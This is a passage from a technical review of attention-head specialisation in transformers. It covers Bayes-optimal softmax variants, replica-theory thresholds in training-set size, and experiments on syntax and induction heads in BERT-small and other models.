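Shrinking a head's vector to zero doesn't remove the loss it adds either. A head with a zero vector attends equally to all ten tokens, and averaging it with one perfect head gives a loss of 0.225. By contrast, spare erf units can shrink to zero and stop contributing, and a surplus head in the regression models can lose its output weight.

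For some signals, the softmax layer cannot avoid this problem. The average attention on the right token can reach 1 only if every head attends fully to it, and a head that does so for a signal $\theta$ cannot also do so for $-\theta$. If both occur with some probability, the loss therefore has a positive lower limit, whatever the head vectors are. Sagitova and colleagues describe the condition as a signal that is not confined to a half-space. The flipping signal avoids this limit because all heads can lean towards the constant direction and keep a positive overlap with every signal that occurs.

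The limit depends on the kind of signal. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) showed in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* that softmax attention reaches the lowest error any predictor can achieve when the signal has one hidden direction of fixed sign.

### Deriving Bayes-softmax

The lowest possible error, called the Bayes risk, belongs to a predictor that knows the hidden directions and the distribution of $\theta$. Since the loss is a squared error, the best output is the average of all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

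$$\hat y_{\text{Bayes}}=\sum_{\ell}P(j=\ell\mid X)\,X_\ell .$$

To find these probabilities, compare how likely token $X_\ell$ is if it carries the signal $\hat k(\theta)$ with how likely it is if it is pure noise. For Gaussian noise, the ratio is $\exp(\hat k(\theta)\cdot X_\ell-\|\theta\|^2/2)$. Suppose that $\theta$ can take $H$ values $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^H$ with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_H$. Averaging the ratio over these values and comparing tokens gives

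$$P(j=\ell\mid X)=\frac{\sum_h e^{\,k_h\cdot X_\ell+b_h}}{\sum_{\ell'}\sum_{h'}e^{\,k_{h'}\cdot X_{\ell'}+b_{h'}}},\qquad k_h=\hat k(\theta^h),\quad b_h=\log p_h-\tfrac12\|\theta^h\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is an attention layer with one head for each possible value of $\theta$. Sagitova and colleagues call it Bayes-softmax. An ordinary softmax normalises each head separately, but Bayes-softmax divides every head's exponentials by one sum over all heads and tokens, so a head with low scores contributes almost nothing. A layer with these vectors and biases reaches the Bayes risk exactly.

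The formula for $b_h$ in their paper multiplies $\|\theta^h\|^2$ by $\log p_h$ instead of subtracting half of it from $\log p_h$. This must be a misprint, because the product does not follow from the Bayes estimator, and Catteau and colleagues obtain the separate term $-\|\theta\|^2/2$ for the same kind of data. Only differences between the biases matter, so all biases can be zero for the flipping signal, whose two values have equal probabilities and lengths.

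Softmax-1, an existing variant, is a simpler remedy. It adds a constant $e^{b_h}$ to the denominator of each head's softmax and multiplies the heads' outputs by a common factor $v$. A head whose scores are all well below $b_h$ then outputs almost nothing. Another option is to give each head a trainable weight that doesn't depend on the input.

The table applies these rules to two opposed heads and ten tokens. The useful head gives the correct token a score of 10, the opposed head gives it −10, and all other scores are zero.

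| Rule | Average attention on the right token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, plain average | 0.50 | 0.278 |
| Softmax, best fixed weight for both heads | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| Softmax-1 with $b=5$ and $v=2$ | 0.993 | 0.0004 |
| Bayes-softmax with equal biases | 0.999 | below 0.000001 |

Fixed weights help less than the other two because they can't depend on which head is useful in a given sequence. Sagitova and colleagues extend their softmax proof to fixed weights and conclude that such a layer can't reach zero loss either, but the extension requires positive weights. If we add a third head with a zero vector and give the three heads weights of about 1.13, 1.13 and −1.25, the third head's even attention cancels the opposed head's misplaced attention, and the loss in the table's example falls to zero. This works only when the signal is so strong that the head vectors can be short. At ordinary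 signal strengths, noise makes the opposed head's attention uneven, and a head with constant attention can't cancel it.

For softmax-1, Sagitova and colleagues prove that zero loss is possible as the signal becomes very strong. Their construction uses two opposed heads, with biases high enough to block the wrong head but low enough to let the right one through.

### Trained layers with each rule

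The Bayes estimator assumes the directions are known, but a trained layer has to learn them. Sagitova and colleagues therefore trained layers with each activation on sequences of five tokens, with five runs per setting.

In one experiment, the signal $\theta$ pointed along one of four hidden directions, chosen at random. The Bayes-softmax layer's loss reached the Bayes risk with four heads, one for each possible signal, and adding more made no difference. When $\theta$ was instead Gaussian in four dimensions, it could take infinitely many values, and the loss kept falling as the number of heads grew.

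They also varied the signal strength with two features and four heads. For the flipping signal, softmax and softmax-1 had similar losses at every strength. For a Gaussian signal with equally strong features, the gap widened as the strength increased, and the softmax loss levelled off, as expected from the argument about opposite signals. Bayes-softmax had the lowest loss for both signals and stayed close to the Bayes risk. It outperforms softmax-1 because it normalises each sequence separately, whereas the biases of softmax-1 stay fixed after training.

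Sagitova and colleagues then removed heads one at a time from trained layers with eight heads and four features, each time choosing the least harmful removal and rescaling the remaining output. With every activation function, they could remove about four heads with little effect on the loss. Removing further heads raised the loss much more for softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax than for softmax, and the results varied more between runs. The softmax heads are more interchangeable, and each contributes less.

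The activation also affects whether heads mix features. With eight heads and a Gaussian signal whose three features differed in strength, softmax heads took all eight sign combinations of the features, while Bayes-softmax heads tended to form pairs, each covering the two signs of one feature. This division depends on the signal. For the flipping signal, the optimal Bayes-softmax heads are $\sqrt{\nu_1}\,k_1^*+\sqrt{\nu_2}\,k_2^*$ and $\sqrt{\nu_1}\,k_1^*-\sqrt{\nu_2}\,k_2^*$, which match the two signals that occur in the data. Both combine the two hidden directions, so a head can mix directions and still be optimal for its task.

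## How training-set size decides whether heads specialise (2026)

Sagitova and colleagues trained their averaged heads on a fresh batch at every step, so the number of examples was never a limit. They expected the same model, trained on a fixed set, to specialise only above a sharp threshold in the number of examples, as committee machines do. In November 2026 Catteau and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, found such thresholds.

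### The lowest loss on a fixed training set

The task and the layer of $H$ averaged softmax heads are unchanged, but the training set now has $N$ sequences, with tokens of $D$ numbers each. Catteau and colleagues look for the head vectors $k_h$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2D}\,\|y_\mu-f_K(X_\mu)\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|k_h\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on long head vectors. They let $N$ and $D$ grow together and keep the sample complexity $\alpha=N/D$ fixed. Training time does not appear, because the question is which weights have the lowest loss, not how an algorithm finds them.

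The replica method reduces this problem to a few numbers, as it does for committee machines. The important ones are the overlaps $m_{hf}$ between head $h$ and hidden direction $f$, and the overlaps $q_{hh'}$ between two heads. A further matrix $V$ describes overfitting. Suppose that the heads give the tokens of some sequence the scores $\omega_\ell$ when that sequence is not in the training set. Adding the sequence to the training set moves the scores to the values $Z_\ell$ that minimise

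$$\frac12\sum_\ell\big(\delta_{\ell j}-a_\ell(Z)\big)^2+\frac12\sum_\ell(Z_\ell-\omega_\ell)^{\top}V^{-1}(Z_\ell-\omega_\ell),$$

where $j$ is the informative token and $a_\ell(Z)$ is the average attention on token $\ell$. The first term is the error on this sequence, and the second is the cost of moving the scores. If $V$ is large, the scores move easily and the training error falls well below the test error. A strong penalty makes $V$ small.

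The calculation assumes that all replicas are alike, which nobody has proved for this loss. Catteau and colleagues therefore compared it with simulations. They trained the layer on the whole training set at once with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, starting from random weights with no overlap with the hidden directions. They ran each setting ten times.

| Signal | Variances or squared weights | Tokens | Heads | $\lambda$ | $D$ | Solutions as $\alpha$ grows |
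|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.1 and 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 2,000 | identical, then specialised |
| Flipping | 0.5 and 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.065 | 6,000 | identical, then noise-fitting, then specialised |
| Gaussian | 5 and 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 4,000 | no feature, then the stronger, then both |

In these settings, the trained heads had the overlaps and errors that the theory predicts for the lowest-loss solution. In the hidden-unit experiments, by contrast, gradient descent needed more than twice as many examples as the best possible student. A likely reason for the difference is that the transitions here are continuous. At the threshold the unspecialised solution becomes unstable, so training can lower the loss by moving the heads away from it.

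### Three solutions for two heads

Catteau and colleagues find three kinds of lowest-loss solution for two heads and the flipping signal, which combines a constant direction with one that changes sign at random. Both heads always have the same positive overlap with the constant direction, so the solutions differ only in the other overlaps.

| Solution | Overlaps of heads 1 and 2 with the flipping direction | Distance $q_\perp$ between the heads |
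|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | 0 and 0 | zero |
| Noise-fitting heads | 0 and 0 | positive |
| Specialised heads | $a$ and $-a$ | positive |

The distance is $q_\perp=\frac12(q_{11}+q_{22}-2q_{12})$, which is half the squared distance between the two head vectors, divided by $D$.

With $\lambda=0.2$, the heads go directly from identical to specialised, and $a$ grows continuously from zero. Each head then responds to one sign of the flipping direction while still overlapping with the constant direction.

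A learner can start to pick up the constant direction from any number of examples, because the average of the training answers points partly along it however few there are. The flipping direction cancels out of the average, so the learner has to find it from how the answers vary, and with few examples chance variation hides it.

With a weaker penalty, $\lambda=0.065$, the heads differ without specialising over a range of training-set sizes. Almost all of the 6,000 directions in a head vector carry no signal. When the penalty on long vectors is weak, the heads can use these directions to fit chance patterns in the training sequences, and two different heads can fit more of these patterns than two identical ones. This resembles the memorisation state that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found for hidden units.

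The attention maps of two such heads would look different on new data too. On a token of pure noise, their scores differ by a random amount with variance $2q_\perp$. If $q_\perp$ were 0.5, the typical difference would be about 1, enough to change a token's weight relative to the others by a factor of 2.7. On the informative token, the average difference is zero whichever sign the flipping direction has. For specialised heads, it is $2a\sqrt{\nu_2}$ for one sign and $-2a\sqrt{\nu_2}$ for the other, where $\nu_2$ is the strength of the flipping direction. Specialisation therefore appears as a score difference that changes with the signal.

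Noise-fitting heads also delay specialisation. Lowering a strong penalty at first lets heads specialise with fewer examples, but once the noise-fitting solution has the lowest loss, lowering the penalty further means they need more. For some training-set sizes, heads specialise at a moderate penalty but not at a stronger or weaker one.

The assumption that the replicas are alike is least secure here. Catteau and colleagues note that weakly regularised problems may need a more complicated theory in which the replicas differ. Their simulations at $D=6{,}000$ support the simpler theory at $\lambda=0.065$, but do not establish that it holds for still weaker penalties.

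### Stronger features need fewer examples

A Gaussian signal has no constant direction, so identical heads can't learn anything useful from it. In the setting with variances 5 and 4, adding examples at first raises the test error, because the heads only fit noise. Once the training set reaches a first threshold size, the heads begin to align with the stronger feature, and at a second threshold they begin to align with the weaker one. The test error falls after each threshold.

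In the phase diagram for this signal, the two variances always sum to 9, but how unequal they are varies. Equally strong features share one threshold. When the strengths differ, the stronger feature needs fewer examples. The order is the same as in online training, but here it is a property of the lowest-loss weights for each training-set size, not a result of the path of training.

In this analysis, recovering a feature means only that some heads overlap with it, and one head may still mix several features. In the solutions Catteau and colleagues studied, $H$ heads recover at most $H/2$ features, because each feature needs heads on both of its sides.

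They also calculated how well an ideal learner could do with the same training set. For a Gaussian signal, it can begin to detect a feature of variance $\nu_f$ once

$$\alpha\,\nu_f^2>1 .$$

With variances 5 and 4 and $D=4{,}000$, this happens at 160 and 250 sequences respectively, but the attention layer needs more. So for some training-set sizes, the data contain usable information about a feature but the heads with the lowest regularised loss do not use it. The threshold for specialisation depends on the architecture and the penalty as well as the data.

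A transformer trained on a more complicated task shows a similar order. Catteau and colleagues repeated Yüksel and colleagues' Markov-chain experiment, in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions of decreasing importance. This time they trained to convergence on fixed datasets of increasing size, with a very small penalty and five runs per size. Models trained on small datasets made predictions resembling those of a model that uses only the most important group. As the datasets grew, the predictions came to resemble those of models that use two groups and then all three.

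This supports the cascade in a setting with correlated tokens, value matrices and a different loss. But the comparison is based on the model's predictions, which show which groups the model uses, but not how the heads share them.

### One curvature for examples and for time

The first specialisation requires a minimum number of examples when the dataset is fixed, and a minimum training time when fresh examples keep arriving. For the Gaussian signal, Catteau and colleagues relate these minimums through the shape of the population loss near zero weights. $C$ denotes the steepest downward curvature there along the strongest feature.

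In online training without a penalty, the heads' overlap with that feature grows at rate $C$, so the heads separate after a time of about $\frac1C\log(\sqrt D/\eta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the initial weights.

For a fixed training set, take $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both large, so that the heads hardly overfit and the training error equals the population loss. Near zero, an overlap $m$ along the steepest direction changes the regularised loss by

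$$\tfrac12(\lambda-\alpha C)\,m^2 .$$

The penalty raises the loss and the data lower it. Zero stops being a minimum when $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$. Combining the two results gives

$$\frac{\tau_{\text{spec}}}{\log(\sqrt D/\eta)}\;\to\;\frac1C,\qquad\frac{\alpha_{\text{spec}}}{\lambda}\;\to\;\frac1C .$$

For a feature of variance $\nu$, $C$ is $(L-1)(L-2)\nu/(HL^3)$. This is half the growth rate that Sagitova and colleagues derived, because the loss here includes a factor of one half. Halving the variance doubles both the time and the number of examples. Doubling the number of heads has the same effect, since each head then contributes half as much to the output.

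Catteau and colleagues checked the correspondence with one feature of variance 8, two heads, five tokens, $\lambda=3$, $D=5{,}000$ and $\eta=0.001$. Here $1/C$ is 2.6, so specialisation should occur at a time of about 29 in online training and at about 39,000 sequences with a fixed training set. In simulations, both transitions occurred close to these values.

The formula is exact only when the dimension goes to infinity first, the initial weights then go to zero, and the penalty on the fixed-dataset side is very strong. It covers only the first feature and a signal with zero mean. Catteau and colleagues expect ordinary training and moderate penalties to change the two constants, making them unequal, but not the mechanism.

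Strong regularisation also changes the meaning of the threshold. In the example, an ideal learner could begin to detect the feature from about 78 sequences, but the heads need about 39,000, 500 times as many, by which point the data contain far more than enough information. The number of sequences matters because each one adds to the error term while the penalty stays fixed, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker. If the penalty were proportional to the number of sequences, adding data in this limit would not make the heads specialise. The formula is therefore good evidence that one instability controls both transitions, but weaker evidence that a sudden change during training marks when the data become informative enough.

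### Syntax heads in BERT

A language model has no teacher to compare its heads with. Baherwani and colleagues note that natural language has no single correct attention pattern. Researchers can still use human annotations, such as grammatical analyses of sentences, as a substitute for a few of the patterns a model might learn.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a language model that learns to fill in masked words. Some BERT heads attend mainly from a word to a word it is grammatically linked to. In "the old dog sleeps", "old" depends on "dog". The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words whose strongest attention link points to the word they depend on. In all three runs, the score jumped as the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on a test of English grammar improved abruptly soon afterwards.

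In that experiment, training time and the amount of text increased together. Catteau and colleagues separated them by training a smaller model, BERT-small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. Every sequence kept the same masked words throughout training, so repeated passes added no new targets. The largest dataset therefore had about 1.2 million words to predict.

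Catteau and colleagues did five runs per dataset size, training each model for 10,000 steps. For each run, they took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and computed its attachment score on 1,000 annotated Wall Street Journal sentences. The score is for the best of the 64 combinations of head, layer and attention direction.

The score stayed low for small datasets and rose sharply over a limited range of sizes, where the loss also changed abruptly. In a separate comparison of 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, models with too little data overfitted early and never showed the jump during training seen with larger datasets. The same amount of training can therefore produce syntax heads or not, depending on how much distinct text the model sees. This is the best evidence so far that dataset size matters for the emergence of heads in a language model.

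However, the experiment can't establish a phase transition in the strict sense, because that requires a limit of infinite size and BERT-small has one fixed size. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the rise becomes sharper as model size increases and whether the critical number of sequences follows a simple rule.

### Whether the rise means that heads specialise

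The attachment score uses only the best head, so a sharp rise shows that at least one head has learned to follow syntax. The other heads could all have learned the same thing, or nothing useful.

Scoring each grammatical relation separately comes closer to measuring specialisation, because different heads can be best at different relations. Catteau and colleagues did this for the four most common relations, including those between articles and nouns and between subjects and verbs. All four scores rose at about the same dataset size. This could mean that the model acquires syntax as a whole, but the scores show no sign of the strong-to-weak sequence of features that the solvable model predicts. Less common relations might behave differently.

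A sharp data threshold can also arise when there is only one head. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a single softmax head that has to copy the previous token at every position, so the correct attention pattern is known. They calculated the most probable attention pattern given $P$ training sequences, for a very wide model with strong label noise. In this calculation, the head attends almost evenly to all tokens until $P$ reaches about 300, then jumps to copying. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser followed the prediction closely.

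The jump is discontinuous because of the softmax. To mix a share $s$ of the copy pattern into uniform attention over $L$ tokens, the correct token's score must exceed the others by

$$\log\frac{1+(L-1)s}{1-s},$$

and the penalty on the weights grows with the square of this margin. With 25 tokens, the squared margin rises about sixfold between $s=0.1$ and $s=0.5$. According to the formula of Lavie and colleagues, the benefit rises about sixteenfold over the same range when data are scarce. A large shift of attention can therefore pay off when a small one does not. When they replaced the softmax with linear attention, the head first learned to average over all tokens, through a continuous transition, and then moved gradually towards copying.

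The sudden rise in BERT-small could thus occur because each head needs enough data to learn a pattern, even if the heads don't divide the work. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how the heads differ at each dataset size and check whether those differences correspond to different grammatical relations.

Catteau and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, which varied most near the rise. They suggest that such fluctuations could help to locate a continuous transition, near which small disturbances have large effects. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that runs with different random seeds often split into a group that acquires a capability and a group that does not, and that the share of successful runs changes continuously with scale. If two of the five runs had syntax heads and three had none,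 the average would be intermediate and the spread large. Five runs are too few to distinguish this from a gradual change in every run.

### Evidence that training history matters too

In the solvable model, training reaches the lowest-loss weights, so the dataset and the penalty determine the outcome. In language models, the outcome also depends on the path training takes.

Catteau and colleagues found syntax heads in BERT-small at every learning rate they tried, from half to four times the standard value, but the number of sequences needed depended on the learning rate. They stopped training each model when its validation loss was lowest, rather than minimising a fixed regularised loss, and the learning rate affects which weights a model has reached by then. They propose training to convergence with an explicit penalty as a further test.

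The earlier BERT experiments show a stronger dependence on training history. When Chen and colleagues penalised attention between grammatically linked words throughout training, the sudden rise in syntactic attention did not occur. After 100,000 steps the model's grammar accuracy was 67 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for ordinary training. This is evidence that syntax heads contribute to grammatical ability, although the heads' attachment score did not predict which of several ordinary runs would do better on language tasks.

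After the penalty was removed at 3,000 steps, the model recovered completely and even had a slightly lower loss for a while. When the penalty was removed much later, the sudden rise no longer occurred, because the model had already adopted another strategy, first visible at about step 6,000. Both models trained on the same text, so a sufficient dataset does not guarantee syntax heads.

For induction heads, the training set-up also changes how much text a model has processed when the heads appear. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different numbers of sequences per step, $B$, and sequence lengths, $S$. The number of tokens processed before induction heads appeared followed

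$$N\approx574{,}000\;B^{0.63}\,S^{0.38},$$

with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens at 16 sequences per step and about 410 million at 512. A ninefold difference between runs on the same kind of text can't come from the amount of data needed to make induction heads worthwhile. Aoyama and colleagues also found no significant effect of model size, whereas the threshold in the solvable model grows in proportion to the dimension $D$. However, $D$ there is the dimension of the data as well as of the heads, so the two findings do not contradict each other directly.

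The content of the data also mattered in these experiments. When Aoyama and colleagues selected text with fewer repeated pairs of tokens, induction heads became weaker but did not appear significantly earlier or later.

### Comparing heads without a teacher

Because heads in the solvable model can fit noise, we need a way to check that a difference between heads in a language model reflects structure in the data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) offers one way, using a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, trained on ordinary text.

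They measure how much the loss rises when they randomly disturb the weights of one head and hold the rest of the network fixed. The rise is large if the loss depends on many precise details of the head, so it estimates the head's complexity. The heads' complexity curves were similar at the start of training. They then separated, and heads of the same type had curves of similar shape. For example, heads that attend to the previous token formed one group, and heads that memorise common token sequences formed another. Clustering the curves automatically gave the same groups as separately classifying the heads by what they do.

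Wang and colleagues linked heads to kinds of data by measuring the loss on a chosen type of text instead of the whole training distribution. Two induction heads had almost the same complexity on ordinary text, but one had much higher complexity on computer code. When they disabled that head, the predictions that suffered most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while for the other head they were less tied to such syntax. This is much better evidence of specialisation than two different attention maps, because the difference between the heads depends on the type of input and an independent test confirms it.

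The measure assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the values. Similar complexity early in training does not show that the heads attend to the same thing, so the curves can't show whether these heads went through a stage of sharing one pattern, as the heads did in the Markov-chain task. Wang and colleagues also did not vary the size of the training set, so BERT-small is still the only language model in which researchers have tracked specialised heads against dataset size at a fixed training budget.
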